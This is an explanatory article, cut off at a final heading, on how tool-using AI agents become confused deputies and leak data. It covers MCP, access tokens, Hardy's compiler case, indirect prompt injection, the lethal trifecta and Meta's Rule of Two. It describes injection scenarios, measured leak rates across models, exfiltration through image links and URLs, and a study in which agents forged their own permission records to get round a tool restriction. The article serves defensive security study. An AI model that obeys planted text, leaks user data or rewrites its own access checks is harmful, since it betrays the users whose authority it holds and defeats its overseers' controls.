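# Confused deputies and data leaks in AI agents that use tools: the risks and the host's duties

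## Language-model agents, tools and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can request actions from other software, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, and read the results. Agents usually work with their user's own permissions because they need that access for tasks such as sorting the user's mail. They also read a lot of text that the user didn't write. This combination makes possible two failures known in computer security as the confused deputy and exfiltration. A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is steered by someone who lacks that authority into using it for them. Exfiltration is the movement of private data to a party with no right to it. Both depend on what text the model receives, which program acts on its output, and whose permissions that program uses.

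### One tool call, step by step

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces a continuation. It can only produce text, so sending an email requires a second program, called the host. The host is the application that the user runs. It contains the loop that calls the model, and it decides which of the model's requests to allow.

Before the model sees the user's question, the host puts a list of available tools into the context. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the tool's arguments. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol standard, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required argument, a city name or zip code. The model has little other information to use when choosing a tool. In an older format, documented in *Legacy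 tool use* by the AI company Anthropic, developers wrote these definitions directly into the text prompt they sent to the model. They now usually pass the definitions in a separate field, but the model still receives them as input.

Suppose the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model emits a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the call consists of an identifier, the name `get_weather` and the arguments "San Francisco, CA" and "celsius". The model's output then stops. Nothing has happened outside the conversation yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

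The host then reads the tool's name and arguments, decides whether to proceed, and runs the matching code. That code might query a database or contact a weather service, and it may need a password or key to do so. The model receives neither the code nor the credentials. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, receive only the tool's schema before the call and its result afterwards.

The result ("15 degrees") is added to the conversation as text, with the identifier that ties it to the request. In Anthropic's format, it goes in a message with the role "user", the same role used for what the person typed, although a type label marks it as a tool result. The host then sends the model the whole conversation again, including the model's own request and the new result. The model may answer the user or request another tool, and the loop runs until it stops requesting tools. Because the host resends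 everything, a document that the agent opened in the second round is still part of the model's input in the tenth, unless the host has trimmed the conversation.

Model providers run some tools themselves. Anthropic, for example, runs the loop for web search, web fetching and code execution on its own machines, and a single request from an application may set off several searches before any response comes back. The application normally learns of those calls only after they have run, so its developer cannot stop any of them beforehand.

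### Instructions and data in one channel

After a few rounds, the context contains standing instructions from the operator (the company or person who set up the application), tool descriptions, the user's request, and whatever the tools returned. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text, not the access tokens described later). Labels mark where each part came from, but they are also part of the input. Training can give a model a strong tendency to respect the labels, without guaranteeing that it will.

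*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. SQL is the language programs use to communicate with databases. For years attackers could type fragments of SQL into a web form and have the database run them. Parameterised queries fixed this. The developer sends the command separately from the values that users supply, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent mechanism. Inside the model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can try to mark some passages as data, or train models to prioritise instructions over those passages, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. The article concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as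 they can SQL injection.

Who could have written the text therefore matters. Untrusted content is any text or image reaching the model that someone other than the user or the operator could have created. Even an honest company's home page is untrusted by this definition, because neither the user nor the operator controls what is on it.

Indirect prompt injection occurs when someone puts instructions into untrusted content and the model then follows them. If the model reads the planted text but carries on with its task, the injection was attempted but did not occur. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, but the system will read the candidate's document. Some instructions in outside text are legitimate. A software manual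 consists largely of instructions, and a user may well want the agent to follow them. A filter that looked for commands in retrieved text would therefore flag much harmless text, because the grammar of a sentence does not show whether the user wants it followed.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly referred to users typing text to get round the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered instructions that come from someone other than the user. They argued that connecting a model to retrieved material "blurs the line" between data and instructions, so that an outsider can influence the model in someone else's session without direct access to it. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat assistant (which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4), on code-completion tools, and on test applications of their own. An attacker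 could plant text on a web page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, send it by email, or rely on the user to copy it from a website into the chat. One everyday case involved a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where the assistant could summarise the page the user had open. Text on that page affected the model even when a human reader could not see it.

Greshake and colleagues examined systems from early 2023. Training has since changed how often models follow planted instructions, so the rate for current models has to be measured. Retrieved text still enters the same input as the user's request, however, so the arrangement has not changed much.

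### The Model Context Protocol

Until late 2024, developers who wanted to connect an assistant to a company's files generally had to build each connection specially. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), published on 25 November, offered an open standard (MCP) to replace these one-off integrations. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, trace the idea to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra proposed it to Justin Spahr-Summers and the two spent some months building it. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the project to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Developers downloaded the MCP software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. These counts include a lot of automated traffic, so they are a poor guide to the number of people involved.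 Two other figures are closer to actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) puts MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their January level, but gives no absolute number. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in Claude's directory, which millions of people use every day.

MCP has three roles: host, server and client. The Model Context Protocol specification defines hosts as "LLM applications that initiate connections"; *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Cursor and Visual Studio Code among the products that support the protocol. A server is a program that offers tools and data to a host, and it may run on the user's own computer or somewhere on the internet. A client is a connector inside the host that talks to exactly one server, so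 a host with five servers has five clients. The client fetches the server's list of tools, passes on each call and brings back the result. Since the July 2026 revision, each of these requests has been self-contained. The example in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is a short message with the name of a search tool, the query "otters" and the identity of the application making the call. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the full conversation stays with the host and each server gets only the part it needs, so a mail server does not receive a record of which web pages the agent has read. Most of the protocol's security duties fall on the host because only the host has access to everything.

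### Access tokens, scope and audience

A mail service requires proof that the mailbox's owner has agreed before it releases messages to a program. The usual proof is an access token, a credential that lets software act on an account. Typically the user signs in at the mail service and sees a page that names the application and the access it requests. If the user agrees, the service issues a token to the application, which never receives the password.

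An access token works much like a hotel key card. The front desk checks the guest's identity once and issues a card that opens room 412 and the gym, but not the other rooms or the office safe. A token's scope similarly limits what it permits, such as reading mail but not deleting it. The card won't open room 412 in another hotel, and a token is likewise limited to its audience, the service that may accept it. Cards stop working on the day of checkout, and most tokens expire too. Anyone holding the card can open the door, just as an ordinary access token works for whoever presents it.

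Scopes tend to be coarse. Permission to read mail normally covers the whole mailbox, not just the messages needed for the task. MCP bases its authorization on existing web practice, and the July 2026 revision aligned it with how companies already use OAuth 2.0, the common standard for granting such permissions. Model Context Protocol also says that a server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes allow.

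The model emits a tool name and arguments, and the software around it attaches the user's access token. The model can therefore act with the user's authority even though the token never appears in its context.

### Ana's assistant

Ana, a hypothetical employee of a mid-sized company, uses an assistant that can read her mail and private documents, open web pages, and send messages. She connected her accounts some months ago and agreed to the permissions then. Products with this much access are now common. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a ChatGPT user who asks for help preparing for a meeting may set off calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive with one request.

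| Tool | Authority behind it | Whose text it brings into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | A token for Ana's whole mailbox | Anyone who has ever written to Ana |
| Read documents | A token for every file Ana can open | Ana herself, and anyone who shares files with her |
| Open web pages | No token for public pages, only the host's internet connection | Whoever can write on the page |
| Send messages | A token to send in Ana's name, to any address | The messaging service, which confirms delivery |

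Ana asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's web page and send the summary to a colleague. The model outputs a call to open the page, with the page's address as the argument. The host fetches the page and adds its text to the context. The model then writes a summary and outputs a second call, to send a message, with the colleague's address and the summary as arguments. The host sends the message and returns a confirmation, and the model outputs a reply to Ana confirming that the job is done.

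When the model composes that message, its context contains text by at least four authors. The operator wrote the standing instructions, and Ana wrote the request, which is the only part she has read. The supplier, or perhaps a web agency it employs, wrote the page. The makers of the servers wrote the tool descriptions. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announces a public beta in which servers also supply "skills", written guidance for longer tasks that Claude loads when it needs them.

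Her task requires two of the four tools. The other two remain on the list, and the tokens for her mailbox and documents stay valid during the task.

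## What a confused deputy is, and whether an agent is one

The term "confused deputy" comes from a problem with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the problem in "a nearly true story" from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Like Ana's assistant, the compiler had more access than its job needed.

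### The compiler and the billing file

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler its own permission, a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

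The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file. The operating system checked that the compiler's licence covered SYSX and opened BILL. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm.

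Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some people might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX had other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence. Someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice the change.

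Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It got the user's permissions when the user ran it, and these were meant for writing the debugging output. It also had the licence, which was meant for writing the statistics. A request to open a file contained only a name, so the programmers could not specify in the code which authority to use.

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Under the user's authority, a request to open BILL would fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

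### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone with permission to enter. Unix works this way because a program asks for a file by name, without presenting any credential.

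Hardy's alternative was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would have one capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for BILL to give, and the compiler would no longer open anything by name. Hardy's company built the KeyKOS operating system on this principle. The company's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists (records of who may use each resource), because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

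Capabilities may not always solve the problem. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority helps but does not guarantee a solution. A program that tries each of its capabilities until one works can still use the wrong one for the wrong person, so it must also keep track of what each capability is for. However, they say that if nobody can name a resource without also having the right to use it, an attacker cannot direct a deputy to a resource that the attacker has no right to use.

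The stronger claim depends on a strict condition. In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that capability systems exclude the vulnerability. Mark Miller replied that a deputy is safe if it designates resources only by capabilities, but that this is "such a severe restriction" that many normal programs don't meet it. Miller thought most of those programs would be safe anyway, though not provably so. Another member, William Leslie, described an easy way to write a confused deputy in a capability system, which is to have the deputy put its own capabilities in a map and let the client choose one.

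Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved a different kind of limit. They first define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every resource the attacker wants to change, at least one of two conditions holds: nothing the attacker does affects the resource's final value, or the attacker could have written that value directly. In the first case there is no attack, and in the second the attacker doesn't need a deputy.

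Rajani and colleagues then give programs that fail this test even with capabilities. In one, a trusted program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a place only the trusted program can write to. The program uses the right capability on the right resource, but the attacker has chosen the content. They compare this to SQL injection through a web server. In their small model language, capabilities prevent every such attack only if trusted code never obtains a capability to anything the attacker wants to change. They concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

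Provenance tracking did better. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that could have influenced it, and refuses to write a value with a low-trust label to a protected resource. A full version prevented all the attacks in the model, but the designer has to mark exceptions by hand because some influence is legitimate. For example, a customer who compiles a longer program should get a bigger bill.

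### When the agent can do more than its user

Writers on AI agents use "confused deputy" for two different situations. In one of them, the agent has a permission that its user lacks. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define it this way. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (x, y) is in R if x may access y. An agent that accesses a resource at a user's request is a confused deputy when

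(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the database because it also does administrative work, so it answers the question. It should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

Ana's assistant doesn't meet this condition because it reads her mail and documents with tokens that cover only what she can open herself. If her company had connected the document tool through an administrator's account, the condition could hold, and an innocent question from Ana about pay could lead the assistant to show her files she can't open. MCP servers that manage access for many users can have a related problem with OAuth consent, which is covered later with tokens.

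### When an outsider's text steers the agent

In the other situation, the user has every permission involved, and the agent follows text from someone else. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call an agent a confused deputy when web content manipulates it into misusing its legitimate network and tool access. They write that the ambiguity in traditional cases is about which principal (the party a program acts for) the deputy serves, while with an agent it is about "what the principal intended".

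Several other recent papers use the term similarly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says "the effective initiator is the attacker" while the authority is the user's. The definition in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes the line "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) more cautiously describes injection as "closely resembling" the classic problem.

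Suppose that text on the supplier's page leads Ana's assistant to find a contract in her mailbox and send it to an address outside the company. Ana is allowed to read the contract and to write to any address, so both tool calls go out with valid tokens. The case therefore doesn't meet Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy. They classify it as indirect prompt injection, which they define as requiring that an instruction from an unauthenticated source caused the action and that the action doesn't serve the user's task.

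The older term still fits, at least by Karp's short definition in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Miller started: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." The supplier's text designated the contract and the address. The formal condition is also met if "user" is read as "whoever chose the action", since the supplier has no access to Ana's mailbox and the assistant does. In both situations one party chooses the action and another provides the authority, but the two need different checks. Comparing each request with Ana's own permissions would keep the salaries from her but still let the assistant send the contract.

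A reasonable objection to using the term this broadly is that Hardy's compiler combined authority from two parties, whereas in the contract case all the authority is Ana's and the supplier contributes only words. Hardy's solution, capabilities, therefore only partly works here. If Ana's request gave the assistant capabilities for only the supplier's page and her colleague's address, text on the page couldn't give it access to her mailbox, but the supplier could still alter what the summary tells her colleague. Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities can't stop this kind of attack.

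It can also be hard to say whether an action serves the user's task. In one example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe page tells a cooking agent which of the user's payment cards to use for the ingredients. They count this as a violation, even though they say the purchase serves the task. But under their formula, an outside instruction that serves the task, such as an oven temperature, is not a violation, so this one wouldn't be either. The problem seems to be how specifically the task is described. Ana's task, for example, could be described as "send a summary" or as "send this summary, to this person, with nothing else in it".

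### The stochastic-deputy argument

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of the classical remedies work when the deputy is a language model. In a service that stores data for many customers, a program typically names the customer whose records it wants, and the service checks that the program is entitled to them. This is safe enough with ordinary software, because its code determines which customer it names. With an agent, the model supplies the name, and anyone whose text reaches the model can influence the choice. One successful injection then puts at risk everything the agent's credential covers, including the data of customers who have nothing to do with the current task.

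They call a deputy stochastic if it has more authority than the request needs, chooses what to use by a process with no guarantee of correctness, and receives instructions and data over the same channel. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The classical cures assume a deputy that can reliably tell an instruction from data, and so can work out whose authority it is using.
2. A language model can't do this reliably, because its input doesn't separate the two.
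3. Testing can't make up for this, because a series of clean trials limits the rate of failure without ruling failure out.
4. So the model's correctness can't be a premise of a security argument, and designers have to put the authority out of its reach.

The first premise is too strong as a description of Hardy's cure. Hardy's compiler never had to tell instructions from data. It only had to use the user's capability for debugging output and its own for statistics, and programmers could write that into the code once. Miller and colleagues insist that a deputy must keep each authority tied to its purpose in this way. An agent has no fixed code that does this. Its model matches authority to purpose again at every tool call, based on whatever is in its context. A tool list is rather like Leslie's map, with the model's output choosing the entry. The premise therefore holds only in a narrower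 form, that capabilities protect a deputy if something dependable decides what each one is for.

Provenance tracking is a partial exception even to that, because the system enforces the labels whatever the deputy does. But any part of a model's output may depend on any part of its input, so everything the assistant writes after opening the supplier's page would have to carry the supplier's label, unless the host keeps some text away from the model.

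The second premise holds for the input format, but how far it holds for behaviour varies widely between models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised action when planted text presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 flagship models, and individual rates ranged from 0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 100% (GPT-4o mini). These results come from one author's test set, and most of them are weak evidence about models released since.

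Siu and colleagues suggest that agents may need an explicit mechanism for separating channels. Better separation would help, but someone would still have to judge which outside instructions to follow. Human assistants misjudge this too, and companies deal with it through spending limits and second signatures.

The third premise is the strongest. If a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, but only for inputs like those tested. Attackers choose their own inputs and can try again. Randomness matters less here than the word "stochastic" suggests, because a model that always gave the same answer to the same input would offer no more assurance about inputs that nobody had tried.

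The conclusion follows if a security argument must provide a guarantee. But a model's resistance to injections may still be useful, and Baig and colleagues agree that detecting injections is valuable. A low failure rate may be enough where a leak would do little harm.

Their alternative also depends on assumptions. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. A tool that accepted a customer identifier and validated it correctly served all 26 out-of-scope requests the models made. When they removed the identifier from the tool, no call could make such a request. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the agent got round the tool by forging the record of what it was allowed to see, which it could rewrite. So the alternative works only if the agent cannot change that record. It also limits an agent only to what its user's credential covers, so it would not have protected the contract in Ana's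 mailbox.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's position

In the December 2025 article for the Centre, David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make an attack less likely or less damaging. The article advises them to assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and to limit the system's actions with ordinary deterministic software. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

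This is a milder position than that of Baig and colleagues. It treats the model's failures as a risk to manage and allows for measures that only reduce that risk, such as marking outside text as data. It also changes the meaning of the metaphor somewhat. Miller wrote in Karp's thread that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy", and Hardy's compiler misread nothing. Hardy blamed a system that separated names from permissions, while David C puts the weakness in the model. An agent can have both faults, and a better model would fix only the one in the model. A model that interpreted an employee's question correctly could still reveal the salaries unless it had information about what that employee may see.

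David C also cites a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". For Ana, this would stop the theft of the contract, because the supplier has no access to her mail. It would also stop the assistant from sending the summary she asked for after it read the page, because the supplier has no right to send messages in her name. The host would need to make an exception for the one recipient Ana named, and take that name from her request rather than from the model.

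### What three agent toolkits check

Mellafe Zuvic looked for such a check in the public source code of common software for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. After the model requested a tool call and before anything happened, the software had to check the actual values in the request against a policy and refuse by default.

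None of them did so by default. All three limit the tools an agent can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls "capability gating" (unrelated to Hardy's capabilities). LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model gave, generally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Developers can add a step for human approval. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then calls it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit uses keys with limited scope and a list of allowed actions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and other details as the model supplied them.

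A format check can confirm that an account number is in the right format, but not that the money should go to that account. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this by giving LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an unapproved one in a simulated payment system. LangChain made the change, while a separate program with a list of approved accounts refused the same call.

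The finding covers only the defaults in particular versions of public code, which is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. Mellafe Zuvic reports no attack on a live service and doesn't claim a vulnerability in any of the products. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may have further checks. An agent built with these toolkits becomes a confused deputy only if its developer gives it tools with real consequences and adds no check. Still, the defaults let the model decide who gets paid, and Baig and colleagues say no design should do that.

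### Cases at the edge of the definition

**A malicious user.** If an employee asks for salaries that only the agent may see, the agent is a confused deputy whether the request is malicious or made in good faith. If Ana tells her assistant to send a customer list to a competitor, the assistant is not a confused deputy, because she is misusing her own access. Siu and colleagues describe a case between these two, in which a customer persuades a company's support agent to reveal a pricing method that the operator told it to keep secret. They classify this as direct prompt injection, but it also seems to meet their condition for a confused deputy, because the agent has access to the information and the customer has no right to it.

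If Ana asks the assistant to write to Maria and it picks the wrong Maria, the model has made an honest mistake. It is not a confused deputy, because nobody without authority chose the recipient. If the message contains private data that this Maria has no right to see, sending it is still exfiltration. An honest mistake by a person, however, does not rule out a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler was one even if the user typed BILL without knowing what it was.

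Siu and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that places a proper order through a malicious server, whose operator diverts the goods and returns a false confirmation. The agent has used its authority as the user wished, but the server has abused what it received. This is a Trojan horse, a program that misuses the authority lent by whoever runs it. Hardy calls it the "companion problem". If the server instead returned text that led the agent to misuse a different server's tools, the agent would be a confused deputy.

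An agent can overstep its task with no attacker involved. For example, a cooking agent asked for recipes might look up the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. Siu and colleagues call this capability misuse, and it is not a confused deputy because no outsider is involved. Another of their examples is less clear. An agent ordering ingredients reads a recipe that recommends a particular brand of pan, and it adds the pan to the order. Siu and colleagues treat this as the agent drifting from its task, because the recipe gave no command. But if someone had written the recommendation to sell pans through agents, the same text and purchase would look like an injection. Under the definition that Rajani and colleagues use, the writer's motive is irrelevant, and the test is whether the text changed how the agent spent the user's money. To establish that, an investigator would have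 to find out which part of the model's input caused the purchase, which Siu and colleagues describe as an open problem.

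## The conditions for data exfiltration

Exfiltration is the flow of data, intended or not, from a private source to a recipient who is not entitled to it. It is complete only when the data arrives. If the model asks to send a message containing a contract and the host refuses, nothing has leaked. Whether a recipient is entitled to data also depends on the purpose. For example, Ana's accountant may see her payslips to file her taxes, but not to sell her a pension. Harmless details can also become sensitive when combined. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes cases where an agent combines such details and passes on the result.

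Confused deputy failures and exfiltration can occur separately, because the first depends on who chose the agent's action and whose authority it used, and the second on where the data went. Suppose text on the supplier's page leads Ana's assistant to approve an order by writing to her purchasing department in her name. The supplier has misused her authority, but no private data has reached anyone who shouldn't have it. Suppose instead that Ana asks the assistant to find running shoes, and it types details of her knee operation, which it read about in her mail, into a shop's search box. Nobody manipulated it into doing this, but the shop now has medical information about her. The theft of the contract from her mailbox would involve both failures.

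*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a similar division to argue that any harmful injection must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or let untrusted content trigger something outside the agent's granted capabilities. This covers most cases, but not one where the supplier's page only makes the summary false. The summary would then mislead Ana's colleague even though no private data had moved and the assistant had used only the tools it needed.

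### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three properties that together expose an agent's user to data theft:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent into sending them private data if the agent has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The attacker can instruct the agent through the untrusted content and receive the data through the external communication, even if none of the tools has a bug.

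The three properties are sufficient for an attack to be possible, but not for every attempt to succeed. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) built ten combinations of real MCP tools, each with one tool for bringing in outside text, one for reading private data and one for sending. They ran each combination ten times in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, with approval prompts turned off. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 trials, and nine of the ten combinations leaked at least once. In the combination that never leaked, the sending tool could only create folders in a music collection, and the three tools were largely unrelated.

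Whether data leaked also depended on the model. Zhao and colleagues ran one combination on several models in five applications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 trials each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in every application. But the trials used only three versions of the planted text, and a real attacker could write others. When an agent has all three properties and no other safeguard, only the model's own behaviour can prevent a theft.

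### Whether all three are necessary

By definition, an agent can leak data only if it can access the data and there is some way for the data to get out. The remaining property, exposure to untrusted content, isn't required, because an agent can leak data without anyone attacking it.

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on 180 shopping tasks on live sites, giving them both relevant and irrelevant information about the user. In 1,080 runs with three models and two agent frameworks, the agents often disclosed the irrelevant information. Removing it beforehand raised the task success rate by up to 17.9%. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that the average tool call contained 5.88 items of sensitive data, of which about 3.7 were unnecessary. Health information turned up in travel and financial queries.

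A malicious tool is a harder case. Suppose the operator of a translation server keeps a copy of every document the server receives. Ana asks for a translation of a confidential letter, and the model correctly passes the letter to the tool, which gives the operator a copy. The tool call was itself the external communication, so the agent didn't need a separate tool for sending data.

Strictly speaking, this case involved untrusted content, because the tool description was written by the server's maker, who is neither the user nor the operator of Ana's assistant. The description was accurate but incomplete, and the model followed no planted instruction, so even perfect resistance to injection would not have prevented the leak. If the description had instead asked for the user's recent mail "for context", the text would have contributed to the leak, and the case would fit the trifecta.

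The trifecta is therefore best read as describing one kind of theft, in which an outsider steers the agent through text. Even without such an outsider, an agent can leak data if it has access to private data and a way to send it out.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turned the trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

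- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, the agent should work only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The name comes from *The Rule Of 2*, a rule for programmers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. It allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

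The main addition is "change state", which means altering anything stored in a system, such as a file, an order or an account setting. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it doesn't cover an injection that redirects a merchant's payouts, as in the simulated payment system described earlier, because that attack doesn't require any private data to leave.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule for this reason but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state. He pointed out that this pair can do harm even without access to anything private, and that an exception for it would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B was meant to include any sensitive system, so an agent without B could write and communicate freely, but only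 with systems that aren't sensitive, such as an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it also changes the rule. If B includes every system that matters, an agent that can change such a system has both B and C, and reading one untrusted page gives it A. Harmful actions therefore require only two conditions, untrusted text and power over something important. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) starts from two similar conditions. An attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Data theft requires a third condition only because the agent must also have access to data to steal.

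What matters also depends on the setting. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of agents that held no private data but read each other's messages (A) and had tools for committing crimes that changed the simulated world (C). The simulation is a safe test environment for a researcher, but A and C together would be enough to harm an agent's victims inside it.

Limiting the rule to one "session" causes another difficulty because some agents keep a memory between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes how untrusted text can be saved in one session and gain authority in a later one. On Monday, an agent with no access to private data might read a planted note and save it. On Thursday, it loads the note in a session with Ana's mail and a tool for sending messages. Neither session appears to break the rule unless the host counts the memory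 as untrusted content.

Many useful assistants also need all three properties. Meta concedes that some uses people want will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background tasks where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs). *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, also uses the rule as a supplement, keeping the three properties apart unless a human approves the combination.

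### Outbound channels

An outbound channel is any action by an agent or its host that can carry data to an outsider. Most channels belong to one of five classes, though Willison calls the possibilities "almost limitless".

| Channel | What carries the data | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The text, subject line or attachments | The addressees |
| Web requests | The address requested, or the contents of a form | The site's operator |
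| Links and images in the agent's reply | The address behind the link or image | The site's operator, once the interface loads it or the user clicks |
| Writes to public places | A post, comment or proposed code change | Anyone who can read the place |
| Tool arguments | The values the model fills in | The server's operator |

The classes overlap, since an agent sends a message by filling in a tool's arguments. The list is still useful because a host that checks only the obvious case, email to strangers, misses the other four. *MCP-38* adds a slower route, in which an agent writes sensitive data to a log that an attacker later reads.

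Links and images are easy to overlook because the model doesn't have to call any tool. It writes an ordinary reply that includes an image's address, and the application fetches the image to display it. Some chat services also fetch a linked page to show a preview. Willison (2024) described how this could leak data from a chatbot in Slack, since the service requests the page before anyone clicks the link.

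A "read-only" fetch can carry data out for the same reason. To read a page, the host has to send a request that contains the page's address. The model can put almost any text in the part of the address after the site's name. If that text includes something from Ana's mail, the site's operator can find it in the server's records, even if the page doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that users may never notice, because such requests can happen in the background.

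A tool can leak data even when its "read-only" label is accurate. In MCP, that label indicates whether a tool modifies its environment, and fetching a page generally doesn't. A separate label, more relevant to leaks, indicates whether the tool deals with outside parties. A host that automatically approves every read-only tool is using a label about modification to judge the risk of disclosure. Unlike a changed file, which the user may be able to restore, disclosed data can't be taken back once an outsider has read it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that requiring approval for sending does not prevent disclosure through another permitted path.

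An agent can reveal private information without typing it. If it opens only the pages for one medical condition, or ticks the filter for wheelchair-accessible rooms, the site's operator can infer that the user probably has that condition or needs wheelchair access. Roh and colleagues found that agents disclosed information through their behaviour about five times as often as through what they typed.

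### Private data in a valid tool call

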